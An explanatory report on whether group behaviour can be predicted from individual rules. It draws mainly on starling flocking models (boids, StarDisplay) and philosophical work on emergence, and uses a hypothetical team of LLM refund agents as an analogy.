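# Predicting what groups of AI agents will do from their individual rules: the evidence from starling flocks

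## Local rules, group patterns and what it means to predict one from the other

Collective behaviour is what a group does when its members respond to one another and nobody directs the whole. Flocks of birds and schools of fish are the standard examples, and teams of AI programs that exchange messages are a recent one. People can often describe how a single member behaves, sometimes in a few lines, and want to predict from that description what the group will do. When biologists tried this with starlings, a short description of the individual bird produced the wrong kind of flock. They then found some of what the description lacked.

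### Boids and the three coordination rules

The short description of flocking comes from computer animation. Animators in the 1980s had to script the path of every bird in a flock, which was tedious and made collisions hard to prevent. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) proposed programming one simulated bird, called a boid, and letting many copies of it interact. Each boid steers by three rules, in this order of priority: avoid hitting nearby boids, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. Biologists use nearly the same three coordination rules, which they call avoidance, alignment and attraction.

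At every step of the simulation, each rule produces a request to accelerate. The easiest way to combine the requests is to average them. Reynolds found that averaging worked well enough in open air but badly in emergencies, because a request to swerve left and a request to swerve right nearly cancel and the boid flies into the wall. The later version sets a fixed limit on each boid's total acceleration and meets the requests in order of priority. Requests to avoid a crash come first, and requests to stay with the flock go unmet if no acceleration is left.

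Boids released near one another gather, line up and turn together. Small flocks merge, and a large one can split to pass an obstacle. No boid leads. An earlier version in which every boid headed for the centre of the whole flock failed, because scattered boids all converged on the same point at the same time. Reynolds concluded that flocking depends on "a limited, localized view of the world".

Even for boids, the three rules were not a complete description. "Nearby" needs a precise definition, and Reynolds had to try more than one. Under the same verbal rules, the flock bounced as if on springs when the pull and push between boids grew in proportion to distance, but moved more naturally when these forces fell off with the square of the distance.

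Reynolds also left out most of the physics of flight. He used gravity only to calculate banking, which is how far a boid rolls its wings into a turn. The model had no lift, so banking made a turn look right but didn't make the boid lose height. This hardly mattered for animation, where the test was whether viewers recognised a flock, and they did. Reynolds admitted that success was hard to measure objectively, and thought the model suited fish schools and land herds better than birds, which can see much further.

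Starling flocks are harder to reproduce from coordination rules alone than fish schools are, as Charlotte Hemelrijk, who studies self-organisation in animal groups at the University of Groningen, explains in her contribution to a survey of the field, *The 2019 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (Gompper, Winkler and colleagues, 2019). Fish schools are mostly oblong and stay oblong when they turn, and models with only the coordination rules reproduce this. A starling flock changes shape at each turn, and those models do not reproduce this shape variability, meaning change over time in the flock's proportions, volume and orientation. StarDisplay, the model Hildenbrandt, Carere and Hemelrijk (2009) built in *Self-organised complex aerial displays of thousands of starlings*, does reproduce it. StarDisplay adds to the coordination rules a simplified physics of flight, a small and constant number of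 neighbours for each bird to react to, and a roost to stay above.

Hemelrijk's complaint is narrower than it may sound. The coordination rules do produce flocks, only not flocks that behave like those of starlings.

### LLM agents and their specifications

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to text with text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. It receives instructions and some information about its surroundings, sends a message or uses a tool such as a search engine, receives the result, and acts again. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent must also have a memory that outlasts a single conversation and be able to act without a prompt.

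An agent's specification is the written description of how it should behave. It can include the developer's document on the model's general conduct, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and the agent's role in a particular team.

Suppose a shop gives four LLM agents a shared queue of refund requests. All four are told to be fair to customers, guard against fraud, and stay consistent with what the other agents have decided. Each sees the ten latest decisions. Someone who reads these instructions cannot tell whether the shop will end up generous or strict. If a run of honest customers comes in on the first morning, the ten latest decisions will be approvals, and agents trying to stay consistent will have a reason to approve a doubtful request that afternoon. A run of fraudulent requests could instead lead the same four agents to refuse it. The outcome might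 also change if each agent saw a hundred decisions, or if there were forty agents.

Najarro and colleagues point out that a boid runs fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while an LLM agent's behaviour comes from training, and the agent may also decline to act when prompted. The boid's three rules are its program, but an LLM agent's specification is only part of the text the model takes in, so people have to measure how the model responds to it.

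### Three meanings of "cannot be read off the rules"

Someone who says that the refund team's behaviour cannot be read off its instructions could mean that nobody can see the outcome by inspecting the instructions. They could also mean that the outcome follows from a complete description, but only by calculation or simulation, or that it does not follow even in principle. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next.

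The mildest kind of unpredictability is a failure of foresight. Reynolds's boids are deterministic, so the same start always gives the same flight. Their programmer still could not say beforehand what they would do, and complained as deadlines approached that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" *Varieties of Emergence*, a philosophical essay, uses "weak emergence" for roughly this, a fact about the whole that is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts.

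Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt, who wrote StarDisplay's rules, listed five factors in *Some Causes of the Variable Shape of Flocks of Birds* (2011) that they expected to make a flock's shape more variable. Four did, but the fifth, greater variation in the birds' speed, made the shape more static. Their knowledge of the rules led them to mostly correct predictions, but the error is a reason not to rely on inspecting the rules.

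The philosopher Bedau (1997) made the claim about simulation precise in *Weak Emergence*, and this report uses "weak emergence" in Bedau's sense from here on. In a system made of parts, a rule D turns the state of the parts at one moment into their state at the next. A feature P of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be worked out from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and seeing whether P appears. The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters the system from outside, and any chance events.

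Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. These rules are all of D. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, does not grow for ever under them. It spreads irregularly and throws off small patterns that travel away across the grid, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find this out was to run the game, and even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the same steps.

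Bedau conceded that nobody had proved that there is no short cut for the R pentomino, only that people had looked and not found one. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he later treated the matter as one of degree, and Hovda (2008), in *Quantifying Weak Emergence*, proposed measuring the degree by how much simulation a derivation needs. Some philosophers object that this concerns only what people can know, not how the world is built. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection and tries to answer it. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't matter for forecasting, which depends on what people can know.

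*Setting the Demons Loose* offers a more useful challenge, denying that the need to simulate a system makes it unpredictable. This seems right, since anyone with a complete description of a flock and a computer that can simulate it faster than real time can produce the forecast in time. But for an open system, Bedau's definition requires the description to include every outside influence, such as each falcon that appears over the roost or each customer who writes to the shop. Bedau accepted that such systems are predictable only "in principle".

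StarDisplay fits Bedau's description well, with the same reservation about proof. Hildenbrandt and colleagues specified individual birds and their surroundings, simulated thousands of them flying, and measured the flocks that formed. They had no formula for deriving the flock's shape from the rules.

An older claim is that the group's behaviour does not follow from its members' rules even in principle. According to the encyclopedia entry *Emergent Properties*, the philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that some properties of a whole cannot "even in theory" be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. Philosophers now call this strong emergence. Bedau found it "uncomfortably like magic" and could find no active research programme that used it.

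StarDisplay is evidence against the strong emergence of flock shape, because it produces variable shapes from nothing but individuals and their surroundings. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulated flocks resemble real ones. Hildenbrandt and colleagues compared their model with measurements of ten flocks over Rome, and ten of their 18 statistical tests agreed with the measurements. In the others the model fell short in various ways. For example, its flocks were too thin and flew too level. The flatness of the simulated flocks does not count as evidence, because they set the birds' pull towards a preferred height to make the flocks flat, as real ones are. The feature in dispute is how a flock's proportions change during turns. These changes do not appear among the things they tuned for, and emerged when they ran the model.

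Part of Broad's claim still holds. Broad was referring to parts studied alone or in other wholes, and studying a starling on its own would never reveal how many neighbours it follows. The figure in StarDisplay, six or seven, came from measurements of flocks. Bedau likewise argues that, in systems where each part responds to its neighbours, understanding a part in isolation or in a few simple settings is not the same as understanding it in all settings. "Derivable from the individuals" therefore has to mean derivable from how individuals behave in a group. Testing one refund agent with an empty list of past decisions would not show how it behaves when the list has decisions in it.

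### What a complete description has to contain

If the group's behaviour follows only from a complete description, it matters what that description includes. For flocks and teams of agents, it has at least six parts.

| Part of the description | In a starling flock | In the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination rules, or their counterpart | Move towards neighbours, align with them, avoid collision | Stay consistent with the others' decisions |
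| Interaction set | The six or seven nearest birds | The agents behind the ten latest decisions |
| Physical or technical constraints | Banking and near-constant speed | Delays, available tools, how much text the model can take in |
| Environment | The roost, predators | The customers and their requests |
| Group size | Hundreds or thousands | Four or forty |
| History | Where each bird already is and where it is heading | Decisions already on the list |

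The interaction set is the set of others that one individual reacts to at a given moment. It is listed separately from the coordination rules because the same rule can produce different group patterns when the interaction set changes. In boids, the rule "stay close" produced a flock when it applied to neighbours, but made the group collapse to one point when it applied to everybody. For birds, the physical constraints are flight constraints, which limit how a bird can carry out a movement it intends. A bird that rolls into a turn redirects part of its lift sideways, so it has less lift to hold it up. This effect isn't part of the rules about neighbours, but it changes where the bird goes, and its neighbours react to that.

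The environment may affect a flock's behavior more than an observer would guess. Reynolds noticed that a boid flock left to itself settled into a steady state and became dull to watch, and he suspected that much of the complexity of real flocks comes from the complexity of their surroundings. The corresponding term for LLM agents is "deployment conditions", which covers what the specified agent sees, how many others it meets, and its memory, delays, tools and shared resources. The refund agents' instructions touch on the top row of the table but cover almost none of the rest.

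A missing or mistaken part matters more in some systems than in others, and reading the rules does not reveal how much. Bedau compared the Game of Life with two close relatives. In one, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, where the original allows two or three. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to at most a few still or blinking remnants. In the other, birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, and nearly every pattern spreads without limit as a constantly changing mass. The starting pattern makes no difference to the kind of outcome in these two variants, but in the Game of Life itself, altering a single cell can change what happens to the whole grid.

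A forecaster who had the survival rule wrong by one neighbour could therefore run the simulation without error and still predict the wrong outcome. Another forecaster, working on the variant that shrinks, could predict the broad result without knowing the starting pattern, though not which remnants would be left. People know the general tendencies of the two variants from watching many runs, so they can forecast what a group will do without deriving it from the rules its members follow.

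## How the StarDisplay model makes a starling fly and follow its neighbours

StarDisplay simulates every bird separately. Each modelled starling weighs 80 g, tends to fly at 10 m/s, and has a position, a velocity and its own forward, sideways and up directions. The program calculates each bird's movement every 5 milliseconds (ms). It updates the steering force, which represents what the bird is trying to do, only every 50 ms, because a real starling takes time to react. At cruising speed, the bird travels half a metre between steering updates.

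At each update, the program finds the neighbours the bird will react to, converts their positions and headings into forces, and then adds the forces of flight.

### The evidence for six or seven neighbours

Most earlier flocking models let a bird react to every other bird within a fixed distance. Hildenbrandt and colleagues instead had each bird react to a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they were. They based this on a field study in Rome, *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), in which Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings above their roost at Termini railway station between December 2005 and February 2006. Cameras 25 m apart took simultaneous pictures ten times a second, and software matched each bird across the pictures. This gave three-dimensional positions for about 88 per cent of the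 birds in ten flocks, the largest with some 2,600 birds.

A photograph does not show which birds a starling is reacting to, so the team looked for evidence in how the birds were spaced. A starling rarely has its nearest neighbour straight ahead or straight behind, a gap that would not appear if the birds ignored one another. For the nearest neighbour, the second nearest, and so on, the team found the direction in which those neighbours were scarcest, and squared the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction of flight. If neighbours are spread evenly all round, the scarcest direction is random and the result averages 1/3. A higher value means that neighbours are missing along the line of flight. The value started above 1/3 and fell to it, on average, between the sixth and seventh neighbours, and tenth neighbours showed no pattern.

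This still left open whether starlings react to a certain number of birds or to all the birds within a certain distance. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 m in the densest flock to 1.51 m in the sparsest, so a radius that included one neighbour in the sparsest flock would include ten in the densest. If starlings reacted to all the birds within a fixed distance, those in denser flocks would react to more neighbours. Ballerini and colleagues found no relationship between the number of neighbours a bird reacted to and the spacing of the flock (R² = 0.00021, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). The distance to the furthest of those neighbours increased with the spacing (R² = 0.78). The starlings were therefore reacting to a fixed number of neighbours, which biologists call a "topological" range, rather than to all those within a fixed distance, which they call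 a "metric" range.

Ballerini and colleagues suspected that starlings follow only six or seven neighbours because a bird can keep track of only so many objects. Trained pigeons can tell numbers of objects apart only when there are fewer than seven. The researchers also saw an advantage in following a fixed number of neighbours, which keeps a flock together when it spreads out. In their two-dimensional simulations of 200 birds meeting a predator, flocks whose members followed all neighbours within a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces, while flocks whose members each followed three neighbours most often stayed whole.

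The evidence is good but indirect. It comes from ten flocks, and Ballerini and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss any reaction that doesn't affect the birds' spacing. *Kinetic Models for Topological Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* describes the finding as initially disputed but later broadly accepted, though Kumar and De (2021), in *Efficient flocking*, still called the question debated.

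### How the model keeps the number steady

A program could simply pick each bird's six or seven nearest neighbours. StarDisplay instead gives each bird a search radius R and adjusts it at every update:

new R = (1 − s) × R + s × R_max × (1 − N / n_c)

N is the number of birds within the radius, n_c is the target of 6.5, and R_max is the largest radius allowed, 100 m. The factor s sets how fast the radius changes and defaults to a tenth of the reaction time in seconds, or 0.005.

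If a bird with a search radius of 2 m has eight neighbours in range, its next radius is 1.87 m, and if it has five, the next radius is 2.11 m. If it has none, the radius grows by about half a metre at every update, so a stray bird finds the flock again within a second or two unless it is very far away.

The count does not settle at exactly 6.5. The radius stops changing when the new R equals the old one, which happens when

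N = n_c × (1 − R / R_max)

For a radius of 2 m, the count settles at 6.37 neighbours. Hildenbrandt and colleagues say the radius stays the same when a bird has exactly the target number of neighbours, but by their own formula it shrinks slightly. The difference is trivial in a dense flock, because the number of neighbours is a whole number that keeps fluctuating, and they tuned s to keep it within about one of 6.5. The difference would start to matter in a very sparse group, because with a radius of 20 m the count would settle near 5.2.

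### From neighbours to a steering force

The three coordination rules become three forces. Separation pushes the bird away from its neighbours:

separation = −(w_s / N) × sum of g(d) × u

For each neighbour, u is an arrow of length one pointing towards it and d is its distance. The weight w_s is 1 newton (N), more than the bird's own weight of 0.78 N. The function g, which sets how the push fades with distance, equals 1 within 0.2 m, half a starling's wingspan. Beyond that it falls along one side of a bell curve, to about 0.7 at 1 m and 0.2 at 2 m. The push from each neighbour therefore depends on its distance in metres, even though the neighbours are chosen topologically.

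Cohesion pulls the bird towards its neighbours:

cohesion = C × (w_c / N*) × sum of u

The weight w_c is also 1 N. N* leaves out any neighbour in a 90-degree blind zone behind the bird, and neighbours closer than 0.2 m exert no pull. C measures how near the bird is to the edge of the flock. The program calculates it by averaging the arrows pointing from the bird to all others within twice the search radius. For a bird deep inside the flock, these arrows point in all directions and nearly cancel, so C is close to 0. At the edge they mostly point inwards, and C is between 0.5 and 0.75, so birds there feel a much stronger pull. Hildenbrandt and colleagues included this effect because real starling flocks are denser at the edge, perhaps as a defence against predators.

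The alignment force turns the bird towards the average heading of its neighbours, the same ones used for cohesion. The program adds up the differences between each neighbour's forward direction and the bird's own, keeps only the direction of the total, and applies a force of 0.5 N that way. The force is therefore equally strong whether the bird's heading differs from its neighbours' by a little or a lot.

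Three more forces complete the steering. Speed control pushes the bird back towards its cruising speed v₀:

speed control = (m / τ) × (v₀ − v)

With a mass m of 0.08 kg and a time constant τ of one second, a bird flying 1 m/s too slowly gets a forward push of 0.08 N. When a bird leaves a circle 150 m in radius, the roost force pushes it sideways to turn it back. This force is strongest when the bird is heading straight out, half as strong when it flies along the edge, and zero when it is heading straight back in. The roost force also has a vertical part, which pulls the bird towards a preferred height more strongly the further it has strayed. Finally, the model adds a small push in a random direction to represent everything it leaves out. Hildenbrandt and colleagues describe this noise as a tenth of the steering force, but they scaled the steering force to average about 1 N, so the default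 noise of 0.01 N is closer to a hundredth.

A steering force of about 1 N is of the same order of magnitude as the forces that keep the bird in the air, so neither makes the other negligible.

### Flight and banking

StarDisplay treats the bird as a small aeroplane with fixed wings. Four forces act on it: lift, drag, thrust and gravity. At cruising speed in level flight, lift equals the bird's weight. At other speeds it changes with the square of the speed:

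lift = (v / v₀)² × m × g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Drag is always lift divided by 3.3, a ratio from measurements of starlings. Thrust stays at 0.24 N, exactly enough to cancel drag at 10 m/s. If the bird slows to 9 m/s, its lift drops to about 0.64 N and it starts to sink. Its drag drops to 0.19 N, less than the thrust, so the bird speeds up again. Lift, drag and thrust therefore keep the speed close to 10 m/s even without the speed control force. Near-constant speed is one of the two flight constraints in the model.

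The other is banking, which the model carries out in small steps. It takes the sideways part of the steering force and divides it by the bird's mass to get a sideways acceleration, a. Then, every 5 ms, it rolls the bird further in by one angle and back towards level by another:

tan(roll in) = 10 × a × Δt

tan(roll out) = 1 × sin(β) × Δt

β is the present angle of bank and Δt is the time step. A hard turn therefore makes the bird roll quickly, and a steeply banked bird has a stronger tendency to level out. The weights of 10 and 1 make the bird roll into a turn faster than it rolls out.

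Lift points straight up from the wings, so it tilts with the bird. If the bird banks at 30 degrees and its total lift stays at 0.78 N, the upward part of the lift is 0.78 × cos 30°, or about 0.68 N, and the sideways part is 0.78 × sin 30°, or about 0.39 N. The upward part is 0.10 N less than the bird's weight, so the bird begins to sink, accelerating downwards at about 1.3 m/s². The sideways part accelerates the bird towards the inside of the turn at 0.39 / 0.08, or about 4.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, this alone bends the path into a circle with a radius of 10² / 4.9, or about 20 m.

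The model's steering force adds to these figures. Another 0.39 N of sideways force, well within the steering force's usual range, would halve the radius to about 10 m. Hildenbrandt and colleagues also note that once the bird has rolled, part of the sideways acceleration is in the direction of lift, and they treat this as offsetting some of the loss.

The program now adds the steering force to the flight forces, divides the total by the bird's mass, and uses the result to update first the velocity and then the position. During a turn, the modelled bird banks, loses upward lift and drops. After the sharpest point of the turn, it rolls back and regains lift, but it is still descending and its horizontal speed rises. It then slowly returns to its original height and speed.

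The model greatly simplifies flight. The wings don't flap, and every bird has the same weight and wings. There is no wind, although it blew at up to 12 m/s during the Rome observations, faster than a modelled starling usually flies. The birds also don't leave wakes that affect those behind. Wakes are probably the least serious omission, because birds that exploited one another's wakes would have to keep fixed distances in metres, and Ballerini and colleagues found that starlings don't.

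### Which numbers came from data and which patterns emerged

Hildenbrandt and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from measurements of individual birds or of the roost, and adjusted others until the simulated flocks looked right.

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, cruising speed, ratio of lift to drag | 80 g, 10 m/s, 3.3 | Measurements of starlings |
| Reaction time | 50 ms | Laboratory test of startled starlings |
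| Number of neighbours | 6.5 | Photographs of flocks in Rome |
| Zone of strongest avoidance | 0.2 m | Half a starling's wingspan |
| Radius of the roost area | 150 m | Flight area above Termini |
| Reach of the separation force | 4 m | Fit to the spacing of the Rome flocks |
| Weight of separation | 1 N | Fit: collisions never happen |
| Weight of alignment | 0.5 N | Fit by eye to videos |
| Weights for rolling in and out | 10 and 1 | Fit by eye to videos |
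| Pull towards the preferred height | 0.2 N | Fit: flocks stay flat and level |

With this many adjustable numbers, a model can match almost any single pattern. Hildenbrandt and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and answered that they had not tuned the model to produce most of the patterns they compared with real flocks. For instance, they set the average distance between neighbours, but not how much distances vary around that average or how birds move within a turning flock. When a small simulated flock turns, all the birds follow curves of about the same length and radius, so a bird on the left of the flock before a right turn can end up on the right after it, as also happens in rock doves. Whole flocks also tilt as they turn, although no rule makes a bird stay level with its neighbours.

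They acknowledged two exceptions, the flatness of the flocks and the angle at which a bird has its nearest neighbour. Simulated birds at first lined up behind one another, because the usual blind zone kept them from avoiding a bird at their back. Removing the blind zone from the separation force, while keeping it for cohesion and alignment, moved the nearest neighbours to the side, as in the flocks over Rome. Hildenbrandt and colleagues still list this angle among the model's matches with the data, but it is weaker evidence than the other matches.

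### How well the simulated flocks match those in Rome

For each of the ten flocks from Rome, Hildenbrandt and colleagues ran the model with the same number of birds and adjusted the cruising speed and the reach of separation until the model's speed and spacing matched the real flock's. The 18 statistical tests compared other traits, and the model agreed with the data in ten of them.

The model's average proportions were close to those measured in Rome. Over the ten flocks, the longest dimension averages 5.5 times the thickness in the model and 5.2 times in Rome, and the middle dimension averages 2.9 and 2.8 times. Individual flocks can differ much more. The longest dimension of one Rome flock was 4.1 times its thickness, while that of its simulated counterpart was 8.6 times. A test on ten pairs can miss differences like this if they don't all go in the same direction, so "agreed" here often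 means only that the test found no consistent difference.

The model's clearest failure is the size of its flocks. All ten simulated flocks take up less space than the real ones, by about 1 per cent to two thirds, and all ten are thinner. Some of the difference in volume may come from how the two teams measured it. Hildenbrandt and colleagues counted the occupied cells of a grid, which leaves out gaps between birds, while the Rome team measured the whole space inside the flock's border. Measurement can't explain the difference in thickness, because the methods used should make the simulated flocks look thicker. The Rome team took the diameter of the largest ball that fits inside the flock, which gives a smaller figure than the box that Hildenbrandt and colleagues drew round theirs.

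The simulated flocks also stay too close to one height. Their direction of travel is on average about 2 degrees off the horizontal, compared with 7 or 8 degrees for the real flocks in Rome. Real flocks are denser at the edge than in the middle, but the simulated ones are slightly sparser there, even with the extra pull at the edge. Larger simulated flocks are also wider relative to their thickness, but the ten Rome flocks show no such trend.

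At any moment, groups of neighbouring birds deviate from the flock's average velocity in a similar way, and these groups are larger in longer flocks. In a later comparison, Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt found that for every extra 10 m of flock length, the groups extend about 4.4 m further in StarDisplay but 3.5 m further in real starlings, so the simulated birds are too closely coordinated.

The Rome data provide little evidence about how flocks vary in shape. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2008), in *An empirical study of large, naturally occurring starling flocks*, kept only ten of about 500 recorded sequences because they needed compact flocks with sharp edges, close enough to photograph well. This ruled out the flocks that change shape most dramatically, which contain tens of thousands of birds and fly more than 200 m above the roost. Also, nobody had measured how a starling flock's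 shape changes from second to second, so Hildenbrandt and colleagues could only compare their simulated turns with videos by eye. The numerical fit is therefore stronger evidence that the model reproduces a typical flock than that it reproduces changes of shape.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why the simulated flocks are too small. Hildenbrandt and colleagues suspected that the cause was the lack of falcons, gulls and gusts to disturb the simulated birds. *Predator induced waves in self-organized flocks of starlings* (Braam, 2012), a student project at Groningen, attributes the difference to reaction times. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt (2015), in *Diffusion and Topological Neighbours in Flocks of Starlings*, examined the separation force. StarDisplay averages the pushes from all six or seven neighbours, and pushes from opposite sides cancel, much as opposing accelerations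 did when Reynolds averaged them in his boids. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt therefore made each bird avoid only its nearest neighbour, while it still followed six or seven for cohesion and alignment.

Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt tested how birds move about inside a flock when each avoids only one neighbour instead of six or seven. The average squared distance a bird has moved relative to the flock's centre grows with time t as D × t^α. For a random walk α is 1. In real starling flocks it is about 1.7, so birds drift from their starting places faster than they would in a random walk. The model gave an α between 1.68 and 1.76, but with six or seven neighbours to avoid, D was only 0.22 to 0.29, and the birds mixed far too slowly. With one neighbour to avoid, D rose to between 1.49 and 2.85, and the movement came much closer to that of real flocks. The flocks also took up more space, though still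 less than the real flock of 1,246 birds used for comparison.

Photographs from Rome gave one number for how many neighbours a starling reacts to, and the original StarDisplay used it for all three coordination rules. That number may well fit how a starling follows its neighbours but not how it avoids them, and nobody could have known this from the number alone.

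## What happens to flock shape when one part of the model is changed

In their 2011 study, Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt changed one part of StarDisplay at a time, because a good match between simulated and real flocks doesn't show which part of the simulation produces it. They varied the number of birds, the size of each bird's interaction set, the pull of the roost, banking, and how freely the birds could change speed. They kept the weights for attraction, alignment and avoidance the same throughout.

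Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt hypothesised that a flock changes shape more when birds in different parts of it behave differently at the same moment. The idea came partly from schools of fish. When a predator attacks, the nearest fish flee while those further away keep following their neighbours, and the school takes on unusual shapes. The researchers reasoned that local differences in a starling flock should be larger if the flock is bigger, each bird follows fewer neighbours, the flock turns more sharply, the birds bank, or their speeds vary more. They therefore expected each of these five changes to increase shape variability.

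### How to measure a flock's shape

Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt drew two boxes round each flock, one of which lines up with the flock itself. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the birds are most spread out, and the flock's length in that direction is its longest dimension, I₃. The middle and shortest dimensions, I₂ and I₁, lie at right angles to it. Because the flocks are flat, I₁ is roughly their thickness. The ratio I₃/I₁ compares the longest dimension with the thickness, and I₃/I₂ measures how oblong the flock looks from above.

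The other box lines up with the direction of travel. L/W is its length in that direction divided by its width, so it is above 1 for a long flock and below 1 for a wide one.

The two boxes can give different ratios. Suppose a flock measures 50 m by 20 m from above and flies sideways, with its long side in front. I₃/I₂ is 2.5 and L/W is 0.4. If the flock then flies lengthwise without any bird changing places, I₃/I₂ stays at 2.5 but L/W rises to 2.5. Shape variability covers both changes in a flock's proportions and changes in its orientation to its direction of movement, and the two turn out to have different causes.

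Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt measured volume with the grid count already described, using cells as wide as the average distance between nearest neighbours. They averaged measurements taken once a second for 30 minutes. They compared how much shapes varied using one-minute traces of these measurements and films of the simulations. They report statistical tests for how well the birds were aligned, but not for how much the flock's shape changed. The lack of such tests matters little where a flock goes from changing constantly to hardly changing, but it would matter for ranking the five causes by the size of their effect.

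They also needed to measure how differently the birds were behaving. One measure is polarisation, which is 1 when all the birds fly in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. They calculated it for the whole flock and for each bird's own neighbourhood. The other measure is the correlation length. It begins with each bird's deviation from the flock's average velocity V:

u_i = v_i − V

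The program then averages the inner product of the deviations, u_i · u_j, over all pairs of birds a distance r apart. The average is positive for close neighbours, which tend to deviate in the same way. Since all the deviations in a flock add up to zero, the average must turn negative at some greater distance. The distance at which it reaches zero is the correlation length, which indicates the size of the groups within the flock that move together.

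### Equal-radius and parallel turns

Most changes of shape in StarDisplay happen during turns. For example, two birds fly north side by side, 20 m apart, at 10 m/s, and both turn right by 90 degrees.

In an equal-radius turn, each bird flies a quarter of a circle of the same size, starting from wherever it is. With a radius of 20 m, each flies

(π / 2) × 20 = 31 m

in 3.1 seconds. Both birds end up 20 m further north and 20 m further east. They are still 20 m apart along an east–west line, but they are now flying east, so the bird that began on the right is directly in front of the other. A wide flock has become a long one. After a second right turn, the bird that began on the left would be on the right.

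In a parallel turn, the birds circle the same point, like runners keeping to their lanes on a bend. If the inner bird's radius is 20 m and the outer bird's is 40 m, then in a 90° turn the outer bird has to fly (π / 2) × 40 = 63 m in the time the inner bird flies 31 m.

| | Equal-radius turn | Parallel turn |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the inner bird | 31 m | 31 m |
| Path of the outer bird | 31 m | 63 m |
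| Speeds, if they average 10 m/s | 10 and 10 m/s | 6.7 and 13.3 m/s |
| Positions after the turn | One behind the other | Side by side |
| Flock that was wide before the turn | Long | Still wide |

The flight constraints in StarDisplay make a parallel turn this tight nearly impossible. Lift in the model grows with the square of speed, so at 6.7 m/s the inner bird would have less than half the lift it needs to stay up, and at 13.3 m/s the outer bird would have nearly twice what it needs. Drag and the speed control force would also initially slow the outer bird by more than 5 m/s every second.

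If all the birds start turning together along paths of equal radius, L/W changes but the flock keeps its proportions. Hildenbrandt and colleagues showed this by marking three birds in a simulated flock of 50. The triangle they formed kept its shape through a right turn, but its tip pointed backwards at the start and forwards at the end.

Proportions change when birds turn at different times, so a flock can shrink or stretch in a turn even if every bird flies the same curve at the same speed. If the outer of the two birds starts its turn one second before the inner one, it flies towards its neighbour and they finish about 14 m apart. If the inner bird starts one second earlier, it flies away from its neighbour and they finish about 32 m apart.

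Real birds make turns of roughly this kind. Pomeroy and Heppner (1992), in *Structure of Turning in Airborne Rock Dove (Columba livia) Flocks*, photographed a small flock of domestic pigeons on seven flights, using two cameras at right angles that took a pair of pictures every 0.65 seconds. On average, 76 per cent of the birds finished a turn in a different quarter of the flock from the one they started in. They proposed, as the simplest explanation, that all the birds start turning at about the same time and fly arcs of similar radius. This was only approximate, because some groups of birds turned later than others or on a different arc.

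The best evidence for starlings came after StarDisplay. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks*, tracked every bird through 12 turns that no predator or other visible disturbance had caused. Neighbouring birds flew curves of the same radius at about the same speed. Nearly all the flocks flew with their longest side across the direction of travel before the turn and along it afterwards, as the two-bird example predicts. A few birds near one of the flock's long tips turned first, and the turn spread from bird to bird.

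Pigeons are less consistent. Yomosa, Mizuguchi and colleagues, in *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks* (2015), analysed satellite positioning data from flocks circling near their lofts and found a mixture of the two kinds of turn. On average the pigeons kept their places, as in a parallel turn, but tight turns were closer to equal-radius ones. Errors in the position data also make turns look more like equal-radius turns than they are. Yomosa and colleagues estimated that the birds Pomeroy and Heppner photographed were changing direction at least twice as fast as their own birds typically did, which may explain why the two studies differ. To keep their places in a gentle turn, the outer birds need to fly only slightly faster than the inner ones, which pigeons can evidently do.

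### Banking and the roost

To test the effect of banking, Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt simulated 2,000 birds that could not roll their wings but still had lift, drag and a roost to return to. The birds turned only mildly and stayed at the same height. The flock became long and thin, and bent along the edge of the roost. In an earlier version of this experiment, run by Hildenbrandt and colleagues in 2009, the flock kept lengthening as it circled until it reached all the way round the roost, a circumference of about 940 m. A normal flock of 2,000 modelled birds is about 50 m long.

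At 10 m/s, a bird needs 0.05 newtons (N) of sideways force to follow the roost's edge, a circle 150 m in radius, and 0.40 N to make a turn with a radius of 20 m. A banked bird gets much of this force from its tilted lift. Without banking, steering has to supply all of it, and the flock settles into the gentle curve along the roost's edge.

It is less obvious why the flock then lengthens, because no rule in the model makes birds form a line. The explanation comes from Hemelrijk's earlier models of fish, in which a fish about to bump into the one ahead slows down, opening a gap in front of it. Its neighbours on either side move inwards to fill the gap, and the school becomes longer and narrower. Hildenbrandt and colleagues think the same process operates in StarDisplay, although the modelled starlings avoid collisions more by turning away than by slowing down. The process is also visible in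 normal flocks when they cross the middle of the roost without turning for a while.

The coordination rules therefore give the modelled starlings a characteristic oblong shape, like that of a fish school, but sharp turns repeatedly destroy it. During a sharp turn, the flock loses height and its volume shrinks. The ratio of its longest dimension to its thickness also changes a great deal, though its thickness hardly changes. When banking is removed from the model, the flock no longer shrinks or loses height during these turns.

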